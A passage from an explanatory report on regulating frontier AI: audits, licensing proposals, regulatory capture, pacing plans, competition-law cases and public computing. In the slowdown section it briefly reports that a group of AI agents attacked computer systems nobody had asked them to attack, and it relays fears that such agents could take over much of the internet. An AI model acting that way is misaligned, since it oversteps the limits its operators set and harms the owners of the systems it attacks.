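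However, agreement that a company *should* do something does not imply agreement on a law. A respondent could support audits and still want the company to choose the auditor, keep the findings secret and release the model whatever the audit found.

### The objection that audits shift the burden

The AI Now Institute was suspicious of the popularity of outside evaluation. It argued in April 2023 that relying on outside evaluators shifts the job of finding harm away from the company that built the system, which should have to show that the system is safe. In a separate chapter, it wrote that audits "place the primary burden for algorithmic accountability on those with the fewest resources". Journalists and academics had used audits to expose biased face recognition and predictive policing software, usually with far less money than the companies they were investigating.

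Kak and Myers West, who wrote the institute's report, distinguished such work from audits that a company conducts itself or buys from a contractor. A company can disband its internal team whenever it wants, as Microsoft did with its entire AI ethics and society team in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Contractors depend on the companies that hire them, and in 2023 they had no agreed methods or definition of harm. The EU had already ordered large online platforms to commission audits of "systemic risks", but the law did not specify a method, so the accounting firm Deloitte proposed to apply its own. Microsoft, Google and IBM were also publishing their own auditing tools, which helped them define what a good audit was.

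Some systems may be too large to audit as a whole. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first firms to audit algorithms, said she would never take on Facebook, because its harms were too widespread and varied. A foundation model with thousands of uses presents the same difficulty. An audit can also distract from the question of whether anyone should build the system at all. The AI Now Institute would ban a tool that reads workers' emotions even if it passed every accuracy test.

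Defenders of audits reply that a poor audit industry is a reason to regulate auditors. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* presents audits as a flexible tool, shared between government and industry, that can make companies more accountable without blocking useful innovation. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a plan that leaves most of the burden with the developer, which must assess its own model before outside testers check the work. The regulation of medicines, the AI Now Institute's preferred comparison, works in much the same way. A drug company has to pay for trials and prove that its product works, but government scientists still review the data and inspect the factories.

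The objection therefore applies most strongly to audits that no law requires and no regulator reads, such as those in the White House accord of 2026. It applies less to government inspections, which the AI Now Institute itself treated more favourably. One of its examples was the Australian competition regulator's examination of the ranking algorithm of Trivago, a hotel comparison site. The regulator had to determine whether the company had broken consumer law, and it could take its findings to court. Inspectors seldom have such a clear question to answer under frontier AI laws. California lets each developer write its own safety framework, so an inspector there could confirm that a company had followed its framework without knowing whether the framework was good enough.

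## Licences for frontier models

Under a licensing law, a developer could not release a frontier model, or perhaps even train one, until a regulator gave permission. The developer would have to show beforehand that its model is safe enough, whereas fines come after a breach and sometimes after the damage. SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release, however poor the developer's safety framework is.

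### From application to withdrawal

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed licensing procedure, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. If the law set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ would have to apply before starting. The application would describe the model, give a timetable, predict how the model's abilities will grow during training, and show that the agreed security measures are in place. If satisfied, the regulator would authorise the training and monitor it.

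While the model trains, the regulator and the developer agree on the evidence needed for release. The regulator lists the requirements, and the developer proposes an experiment for each one. For example, the regulator might require that the model give a non-expert no real help in making a nerve agent. The developer could compare how far people get with the model and without it. Anderljung and colleagues would judge danger this way, by what a model adds to what people can already do. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results.

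Anderljung and colleagues suggested four outcomes for the decision, rather than a simple yes or no. A regulator could use these as the conditions of a licence.

| What the tests find | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk, but real uncertainty | An assistant that summarises scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Release it, monitor it closely for perhaps a year, and keep the weights from high-risk parties |
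| Severe risks in some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which germs would evade them | Release it with strict safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't contain | An assistant that could design a pandemic germ and order its manufacture | Keep it secure, do not release it, and consider deleting it |

People may discover new dangers after a model's release, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested a brief reassessment about every three months and before each large update. A regulator could then tighten the licence's conditions or withdraw the licence, as financial regulators can with banks. Withdrawal has little effect once people have downloaded an open-weight model, so the regulator's first decision on such a model is close to final.

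American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the publication of *Certified Safe*, despite more than ten million flights a year. Aircraft inspectors know a great deal about why aircraft crash, but an AI regulator would have to write its list of requirements with much less experience. *Certified Safe* names both the list and the experiments among the main unsolved problems. Another is that a company might quietly use an unlicensed model internally.

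### Permission to train and permission to release

Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence to release a model with the approval of medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. *Certified Safe* recounts how American law reached that point in stages. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking a liquid medicine that its manufacturer had tested for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave officials only 60 days to reject it. In 1962 it extended the period to 180 days and also required trials of whether the drug worked.

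The comparison with drug approval fails on speed, because a licence that took as long would amount to a ban. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, while AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a usable line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

A licence to release a model may also come too late. Before the release, someone could steal the model, and staff and paid testers often use it for months. Or a developer might keep the model private and use it only to produce inventions for sale. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that developers might also need a licence to train models. It could require strong protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run.

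They gave two precedents for controlling development. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it and must fly it under restrictions, because a test flight can kill people even when it carries no paying passengers. Laboratories that hold dangerous germs must register, follow handling rules, let the government check who has access, and accept inspections. The laboratory rules are the closer precedent for a model whose main danger is theft, because merely possessing such a model creates the risk.

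A training licence would require a harder judgment, because the model would not yet exist. The regulator could assess the company's precautions but could only guess at the model's abilities. It might therefore license the company instead of each training run, which would reduce paperwork but make it easier for a dangerous project at an otherwise careful company to go ahead.

### The proposals of 2023

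Altman put licensing on the political agenda on 16 May 2023. In written testimony quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, he proposed "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". The word "or" left open how strict the rules would be, since developers who register a model only notify the government that it exists. But he also wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, wanted the agency to review AI systems before and after release, according to the law firm Pillsbury. IBM's witness preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

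Three more proposals followed within four months.

| Proposal | Models covered | What needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony (May) | Those above a threshold of capabilities | Development and release, though registration might be enough |
| Microsoft's *Governing AI* (May) | The most capable foundation models | Release; also the data centres used for training |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (July) | Models that might pose severe risks to public safety | Release, and possibly training |
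| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (September) | Advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Developing such models |

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman. Their framework, a short outline for a law, proposed an independent body that would license developers and could audit applicants. To get a licence, developers would have to test their models before release, manage risks and report incidents. The senators named GPT-4 as a model the framework would cover, and millions of people were already using it.

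Anderljung and colleagues were more hesitant. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be too burdensome for the risk, and would reserve licences for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that weaker rules could not control. They also wanted agreed safety standards and expert officials to be in place first. The public seemed less worried about moving too early. Anderljung and colleagues cited an April 2023 poll in which 70% of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, up from 52% in a different poll the year before.

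By early December 2026 no jurisdiction had adopted a licence of this kind. The EU can order a dangerous model off the market but does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. China comes closest. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. But this requirement depends on a service's influence on public opinion, not on whether its model is at the frontier, and much of the review concerns the service's output on political topics.

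### What a fixed cost does to a small rival

A licence meant to restrain powerful developers may protect them from competitors. If tests, lawyers and paperwork cost a hypothetical $10 million per model, whatever its size, they would take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's. The same is true of any fixed cost.

| Training budget | Cost of the licence | Cost as a share of the budget |
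|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $100 million | $10 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |

The licence doubles the cost of the project for the smallest developer. It adds to *F*, the fixed cost in the earlier formula for average cost. A company must spread this cost over its customers' queries, and a newcomer has few customers to spread it over.

Waiting for a licence can hurt a start-up more than the fee. A start-up with enough money for 12 months would use up half of it during a six-month review, while a company like Google could pay its staff from other revenue.

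In *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?*, Chakravorti looked back on 2023 and warned that new rules might unintentionally increase the market power of the companies regulators were pursuing. Anderljung and colleagues had also acknowledged this danger. They wanted to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens and proposed public subsidies for their compliance costs. If the government paid $9 million of the compliance costs of the smallest developer in the table, the remaining $1 million would be 10% of that developer's budget, the same share as for the developer that spends $100 million.

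A compute threshold can exempt small developers. At 2023 prices, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million or more, so no developer above that threshold would have paid much more than a tenth of its budget for the licence. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell by 90%, a run of the same size would cost $10 million, and its developer would fall in the first row of the table. The regulator could raise the threshold, but that would leave more capable models unreviewed. It could exempt companies with low revenue, as California does for most of SB 53's duties, but a well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it sells much.

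Thresholds and subsidies therefore reduce but do not remove the advantage of size. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted authorities to have the power to stop licence holders from abusing a dominant position, and governments to support wide access to useful, low-risk models. Those measures would limit what an entrenched company could do to its customers, but would not make the next frontier model cheaper to license.

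### Capture of the regulator

An agency that knows less than the companies it licenses has to rely on them to explain the technology, and may come to share their view of which risks matter. To guard against this, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the agency could consult a wide range of groups when it writes rules, use independent experts, and reassess its rules regularly. They also suggested a "cooling-off" period before former officials work for a company they regulated, and rotating staff between posts so that nobody deals with the same company for too long. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff.

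These precautions work against each other to some extent. Few people understand frontier models, and nearly all their possible employers are companies the agency would regulate, so a long cooling-off period would discourage the experts it needs. Rotation would move those experts away from the subject they know best. Consultation is easier to arrange, but campaign groups can't judge confidential test results any better than inexperienced officials can. Much would depend on whether the government paid enough to keep good people.

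### Abuse by the government

A government that can block dangerous models can also block models it dislikes. A ruling party could delay a licence for a company that had criticised it, or license only chatbots that avoid subjects it finds embarrassing. China's political review of AI services shows that the second possibility is real.

Anderljung and colleagues recognised that narrow political interests or an authoritarian regime could misuse the power to license frontier models. They recommended giving the regulator only the powers it needs and building in institutional checks, but did not specify which institution should hold the authority or what the checks should be. Courts could require written reasons and hear appeals, for instance, and a law could list the only risks for which a licence may be refused. But the more evidence is kept secret for security reasons, the harder it is for a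 court or the press to tell a real danger from a pretext.

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models without a licensing law, first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described this as improvised regulation. A licence with published criteria and a right of appeal might have better protected the companies from arbitrary decisions.

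### Whether the companies wanted protection

Altman's suggestion drew both disdain and applause from experts, according to AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023). In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that some AI executives hoped for a cartel that the government would protect from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said that large companies were spreading fear because they did not want to compete with open-source models. The accusers also had interests at stake, since Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups and Meta was giving away model weights that a licensing agency might have told it to keep.

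Some evidence supports the accusation. Silicon Republic's *What you need to know about the Sam Altman hearing* pointed out that Altman asked for licences but not for a duty to disclose training data. Disclosure would have burdened OpenAI more than its smaller rivals. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied EU officials not to class general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as high-risk. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave what the AI Now Institute called a hedged statement of support.

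At the 2023 hearing, however, Altman said that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GeekWire. Six days later OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. This would have exempted most start-ups, but not any that were close to catching up with the leading companies.

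Altman's later conduct is hard to explain as an attempt to shield OpenAI from competition. Fortune (2025) described his May 2025 Senate testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony, and *The Washington Post* reported his warning that requiring government approval would be disastrous for America's lead. By then Chinese open-weight models had become serious competitors, so a barrier to entry would have helped OpenAI more than before. The companies may have found regulation more attractive while it was distant. Even a sincere proposal can entrench the company that makes it, so legislators have to examine its terms whatever the motive.

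### The plans of 2026

In June and July 2026 the heads of the three leading developers all published plans for regulation. Axios described the plans as converging, because all three leaders wanted outside tests before release and rules limited to the most dangerous models. They disagreed about who should have final authority.

| | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Altman (OpenAI) | Amodei (Anthropic) |
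|---|---|---|---|
| Existing body used as a model | FINRA, which brokers fund and the government supervises | The International Atomic Energy Agency | The FAA |
| Who would decide | An industry-funded standards body under federal supervision | An international forum led by the United States | The US government, using outside assessments |
| Power over a release | Voluntary reviews at first; perhaps a condition of market access later | Certification, with access to markets and frontier models as the incentive | Power to block a release from the start |

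Amodei's plan is the closest to a licence. A government agency or an authorised private tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism, and argued that neither companies nor governments could safely be trusted with AI alone. He said Anthropic had asked only for transparency laws in earlier years because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He thought the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had ended that uncertainty. Anderljung and colleagues set a similar test in 2023, when they proposed reserving licences for models with evidence of large-scale risk.

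Amodei's plan still differs from the licences proposed in 2023. A true licence keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas Amodei's plan makes tests compulsory but lets the government block a model only if it finds an unacceptable risk. An overworked agency would therefore delay releases under a licence and might let dangerous models through under Amodei's plan.

The companies' policy papers agree even less. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, found that Google wanted developers to certify their own models to the new body, and that OpenAI left open whether the government's testing centre could halt a release. Meta rejected reviews before release, warning that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead, and instead offered officials access to partly trained models and technical staff. Anthropic gave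 the most detail on keeping assessors independent. It proposed, among other things, assigning them to companies at random so that they would have no reason to please a client.

The White House seemed most interested in the FINRA plan. Hassabis wanted developers to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release and hoped that the body would be working by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the administration was reviewing a similar proposal, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount. In September, however, the companies signed the voluntary accord, which gives nobody the power to block a model.

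The plans revived the objection that such rules would entrench the leading developers. Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's rules would entrench his own company.

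Amodei answered this charge in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, and that Anthropic supports rules that burden the leaders and spare smaller competitors. He cited SB 53, which he described as completely exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This overstates the exemption, because some of the law's duties also apply to smaller companies that train frontier models. But his main point is sound, since a test required only for frontier models places no burden on a company until it develops one.

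### The dispute over a slowdown

By then the argument had moved from testing finished models to slowing the development of new ones. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). In September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each developer with access like an employee's. Second, developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

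Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

Amodei also defended his view that a pause had made little sense in 2023. He argued that the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough to be worth studying, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra months. This is reasonable as an argument about technical research, but he overlooks that the pause letter's signatories also wanted to use the time to write safety rules and set up authorities to enforce them. He now lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

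Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that every part of the plan benefited Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. Karpf also thought the companies would capture the evaluators. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An AI evaluator would work beside Anthropic employees who earned perhaps five times as much for similar work, and would eventually apply for a job at the company.

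The pay gap is a serious problem, and a government agency would face it too. Karpf is less fair in saying that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asked governments to require other developers to use the evaluators and had already proposed letting the state block releases. But until a government acts, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics of a slowdown also told NPR it could consolidate the power of the leading developers just as others were trying to catch up. That depends on the form of the limit. Suppose company A has trained a model with 9 × 10²⁶ operations and company B has trained one with 1 × 10²⁶, and each can afford to triple its training compute every year.

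| | Company A | Company B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 9 times |
| In two years, if each may triple its compute annually but go no faster | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 9 times |
| In two years, if nobody may exceed 9 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | None |

A limit on each company's growth preserves the ranking and stops B from catching up with A even if a new investor offers B more money, whereas a common ceiling lets B catch up. Amodei told Baker that Anthropic preferred to slow only the very best models, which resembles the common ceiling, and conceded that this would hurt the leaders' business. But in his September essay, he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true only if he meant in the essay that the leaders would keep their positions relative to one another.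 Even under a ceiling, A would keep its customers, its experienced staff and any methods it had not published.

Developers could hardly be trusted to choose between these limits themselves, since the leaders would profit from the first. Competition law might also stop them from choosing, because it restricts agreements to hold back products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argued that a statute would largely remove that obstacle. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified capability threshold, developers who obeyed would plainly not be conspiring. In June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

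## Competition law, public computing and open models

Licensing would leave frontier development with a few companies and control what they release. Other 2023 proposals addressed the concentration of power directly. Competition law and utility-style rules would limit how companies could use scarce resources they own against rivals. Public computing would give researchers another place to train models, and open release would let anyone have a copy of the finished model.

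### Rules that apply in advance

Most competition law works after the event. An authority investigates a company it suspects of harming competition, and may then have to prove its case in court. In October 2023 the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argued in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that this would be too slow for AI. Cases take years and deal with one company at a time, and American courts have narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over the past four decades. Narechania and Sitaraman preferred rules that apply in advance, like those governments have long used for railways, telephone networks and electricity.

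They divided the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models (including the data that goes into them) and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that uses an OpenAI model, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. A few firms dominate chips and cloud computing, so they can influence who competes in models and applications.

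Narechania and Sitaraman answered the objection that AI changes too quickly to regulate by arguing that the products change quickly but the structure of the supply chain does not. This has held up well for cloud computing, where the five largest companies owned a larger share of the world's AI computing power in 2025 than in 2024. The ranking of model developers has changed much more, so detailed rules for them would need frequent revision.

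Vipra and Korinek recommended that regulators first keep the market contestable, meaning that new firms can realistically enter and challenge the leaders. Regulators can stop the leaders from adding barriers of their own, though they can't make training cheap and should not decide how many developers there should be. If the most capable models still come from one or two companies, regulators should treat those companies rather like utilities, with standards for safety, privacy, reliability and fair access.

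Some of their utility rules come from banking. Large banks must hold capital in proportion to the risks they take, and a frontier developer might have to spend on safety research in proportion to the risks of its models. Price caps would be harder to design, because a regulator rarely knows a company's true costs and AI costs change quickly. They suggested collecting cost information regularly, which would also help detect companies that sell below cost to drive out rivals.

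The two parts of this advice can conflict, because quality standards, like licences, would burden small developers more than large ones. Vipra and Korinek accepted that some of their requirements might increase concentration, and left it to competition authorities to compensate.

### The tools applied to Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is a useful case for comparing the tools. Microsoft funded OpenAI, supplied its computing power, sold its models to cloud customers and built them into its own Copilot assistants. According to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, the CMA's summary of its 2025 decision, Microsoft might have restricted rivals' access to OpenAI's models in markets where Microsoft was already strong, such as cloud computing and office software.

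| Tool | General rule | Applied to the partnership | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | A company may not gain control of another if competition would suffer | An authority could block Microsoft's investment or attach conditions to it | An investor can have great influence without control |
| Ban on self-preferencing | A company may not favour its own products, or a partner's, over those of rivals that depend on it | Microsoft could not give Copilot better access to OpenAI's models than a competing assistant gets | Officials have to notice the favouritism and prove it |
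| Separation of business lines | A company may not own specified neighbouring businesses | Microsoft would have to choose between its cloud and its AI interests | Developers lose a source of money |
| Equal access | A company must serve all customers on the same published terms | Microsoft would have to rent chips to OpenAI's rivals at the price OpenAI pays | The same price for everyone may still be too high |

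A developer can favour a company without owning it. OpenAI gave a few companies, including the language-learning business Duolingo, early access to GPT-4. Vipra and Korinek thought such arrangements needed careful oversight, particularly if the favoured company has financial ties to the developer. But a developer also has good reasons to try a new model with a few customers first, so a regulator would have to distinguish legitimate trials from favouritism.

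An equal-access rule has to cover prices, or the chips' owner can keep rivals out by charging them too much. Suppose Microsoft rented chips to OpenAI for a hypothetical $2 an hour and to everyone else for $3. A training run of 50 million chip-hours would cost OpenAI $100 million and a rival $150 million. A single published price would remove the difference.

It would do less about models that Microsoft trains itself. If Microsoft charged everyone $6 an hour, including its own AI division, the rival would pay $300 million for the same run. Microsoft's division would pay the same amount, but to another part of Microsoft, so the company as a whole would bear only the cost of running the chips. Utility regulators have therefore sometimes set the price themselves, at a level that gives the owner a reasonable return.

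Regulators can enforce separation without inspecting prices and contracts. An American law of 1906 barred railways from carrying the goods of any company in which they had a stake, so that they had no reason to favour one shipper over another. Narechania and Sitaraman thought a similar rule would make cloud companies suppliers of a basic commodity, much like electricity. They also thought it would be easier to enforce than equal access, because officials can readily see whether a company owns a forbidden business. They still wanted equal-access rules as well, since even a cloud company with no AI interests could refuse a customer or charge too much.

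Vipra and Korinek were more cautious, treating a break-up as a last resort. One version would bar investors in frontier developers from also investing in computing power or in products such as search engines. In 2019 such a rule would have excluded OpenAI's main backer, and it is unclear who else would have paid for GPT-4. This objection is weaker now that OpenAI can raise money elsewhere. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a data-centre venture with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and Oracle, starting with $100 billion. But Oracle is also a cloud company, so the strictest version of the rule would have excluded it too.

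Narechania and Sitaraman also proposed rules to make switching easier. Telephone customers changed companies more readily once they could keep their numbers, and a common interface for AI models would similarly let a business replace one model with another without rewriting its software. Many developers now accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the industry has partly achieved this without such rules. Vipra and Korinek had warned against letting a potential market leader control such shared infrastructure.

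Narechania and Sitaraman also suggested compulsory federated learning. Each company would train a shared model on its own data and send only the resulting parameter changes to a coordinator, which would combine them. Every company would get the improved model without handing over its records. The leaders would lose part of the advantage they get from having more users, but they would also have less reason to collect good data if competitors shared in the results.

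### What the authorities feared in 2023

In June 2023, FTC staff published a list of ways large companies might distort competition in generative AI. Two were tying, in which a company sells one product only to customers who buy another, and bundling, in which it sells several products as a package. Suppose a business pays $20 a month per employee for office software, and the supplier adds an AI assistant and raises the price to $25. A rival assistant costing $10 now has to compete with one the customer has already bought.

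The staff also worried that cloud companies might give worse service to developers that compete with their partners, or charge customers exorbitant fees to move data elsewhere. They were concerned that established companies might buy promising rivals instead of competing with them, and that employers might use non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor, to keep scarce engineers. The staff did not accuse any company of doing these things to an AI rival. In a recent success for the FTC, Nvidia had abandoned its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the agency challenged it.

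Britain's CMA consulted more than 70 organisations before it proposed seven principles in September:

- Accountability: developers and the businesses that use their models answer for what consumers receive.
- Access: companies can get essential inputs without unnecessary restrictions.
- Diversity: open and closed models both remain available.
- Choice: businesses can decide how to use foundation models.
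- Flexibility: customers can switch models or use several.
- Fair dealing: companies do not tie, bundle or favour their own products in ways that harm competition.
- Transparency: people learn about the risks and limits of what models produce.

The principles had no legal force. They described a healthy market without specifying how much access or choice would be enough, so a company could endorse all seven without changing its conduct. *Guiding the development of AI*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists six developments that the CMA thought could undermine the principles. The first two are harmful mergers and leading firms blocking innovative challengers. In April 2024 the CMA reduced the principles to six by merging flexibility into choice. Pinsent Masons reported that by then the CMA was also worried that partnerships could reinforce existing market positions, although it accepted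 that some might help competition.

### What the authorities did

On 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's return to OpenAI, the CMA began to ask whether Microsoft had gained control of the company. British law recognises three levels of power over another business: material influence, which allows a company to sway the other's policy; de facto control, which allows it to determine that policy in practice; and full legal control, which gives it the right to do so. A move from one level to the next can count as a merger.

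Microsoft admitted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA normally has only four months to act after a completed deal becomes public. The CMA could therefore review the partnership only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page shows that almost 15 months of preliminary work led to a formal inquiry that opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day. The CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control, so it had no power to review the partnership.

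The CMA was still examining the partnership in January 2025, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and kept only a right of first refusal for most of it. The CMA gave this change particular weight. The inquiry may have encouraged Microsoft to make it, but OpenAI also needed more computing power than Microsoft was supplying. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns. A developer can depend heavily on a company that does not control it, and merger law does little to address that dependence.

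Weil, a law firm, lists four other AI partnerships that the CMA reviewed: Microsoft's with Mistral and Inflection, and Amazon's and Alphabet's with Anthropic. The CMA blocked none of them. It found that only the Inflection deal, in which Microsoft hired most of the start-up's team, counted as a merger, and cleared it in September 2024.

Since January 2025 Britain has also had a law closer to the rules that Narechania and Sitaraman wanted. It lets the CMA give a very large company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then impose rules on its conduct there, without having to prove that the company has broken the law.

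| Date | What the CMA did |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ended a long investigation of cloud services and recommended considering strategic market status for Amazon and Microsoft |
| October 2025 | Designated Google in search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms |
| March 2026 | Obtained changes from Amazon and Microsoft on data-transfer fees and on making their clouds work with others |
| May 2026 | Opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software |
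| June 2026 | Imposed three conduct requirements on Google's search service |
| October 2026 | Proposed to designate Microsoft |

The CMA's cloud investigation found that competition "is not working well", according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*. The CMA nevertheless chose to negotiate with Amazon and Microsoft over their cloud services rather than designate them. By October 2026 it thought the two companies could do more for British customers (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). In November it began gathering evidence on the systems that control who may log in to cloud services and the software that runs programs across many machines.

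The investigation of Microsoft's business software bears most directly on AI. The CMA examined whether bundling, default settings and poor compatibility limited the choices of customers who use Windows, Word, Teams and, increasingly, Copilot. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reports that the authority found barriers to switching and was looking at how Microsoft's bundling affects Copilot's rivals. FTC staff had described almost the same risk in June 2023.

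The CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026), nearly three and a half years after it announced its principles. Designation alone would change nothing for customers, because the CMA would then have to design and consult on each rule. The law is faster than a court case but slow compared with AI development, and it has reached only companies that were powerful before the AI boom. The CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets* lists no designation of OpenAI or Anthropic.

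American authorities mostly investigated. The FTC published its study of cloud partnerships in January 2025 without requiring any company to change its contracts. The FTC's ban on non-compete clauses, which Vipra and Korinek had welcomed when it was proposed, never took effect. A federal judge in Texas struck it down in August 2024, and the FTC abandoned its appeal a year later. The clauses were already unenforceable in California, where most of the leading developers are based, so the ban would have mattered more to developers elsewhere.

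The US Justice Department came closest to forcing a separation. After winning a case against Google in 2024 for monopolising internet search, it asked the judge to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder for the company to raise money and so help larger rivals. The department dropped the request in March 2025. In September the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant. The ruling limited Google's ability to use its search monopoly to gain one in AI, but left it free to own the chips, the cloud, the model and the assistant.

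### Public computing

A government can also offer a competing service. Narechania and Sitaraman called this a public option, which the state provides at a set price alongside private services. If researchers and small companies can use a public cloud, private cloud providers have to treat them better or lose them as customers. They also suggested a cooperative cloud owned by its users, who would have no reason to overcharge themselves. Japan was already building a public supercomputer for companies that develop AI.

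The main American proposal was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). A federal task force set out the design in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), and members of Congress introduced a bill to create it that July. Researchers at universities, non-profits and government agencies, and some small firms with federal research grants, would apply for computing time, data and software through a single website. A managing organisation would allocate computing time according to each project's merits and needs.

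The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024. In rough outline, applicants describe their project and how much computing it needs, and reviewers award a fixed amount of time on a particular machine or credit with a cloud company. This suits a university team that wants to test a model for bias, but not a start-up that needs thousands of chips at short notice and wants to keep its plans private.

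The National AI Research Resource task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. OpenAI's president put the company's computing budget for 2026 at $50 billion, which is equivalent to spending the task force's entire six-year request every 19 days.

The difference is even greater for an individual project, because a public resource has to serve many users. Suppose the NAIRR spent its whole annual budget on computing and divided it equally among 1,000 projects. Each would receive $433,000. At the 2023 price that Anderljung and colleagues estimated, roughly $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, a project could perform

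$$\frac{433{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} \times 10^{26} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

That is about half of what Meta used to train Llama 2. Computing has become cheaper since 2023, but frontier training runs have grown faster than prices have fallen.

Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in Bristol in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. One project using the whole machine at 40% of its peak speed would need about 18 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. It would need about a month to match Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Kimi K2.5, the Chinese open-weight model. A government could therefore train a good open model on public equipment, though not a frontier one, if it turned other researchers away for that month and could find the people and data.

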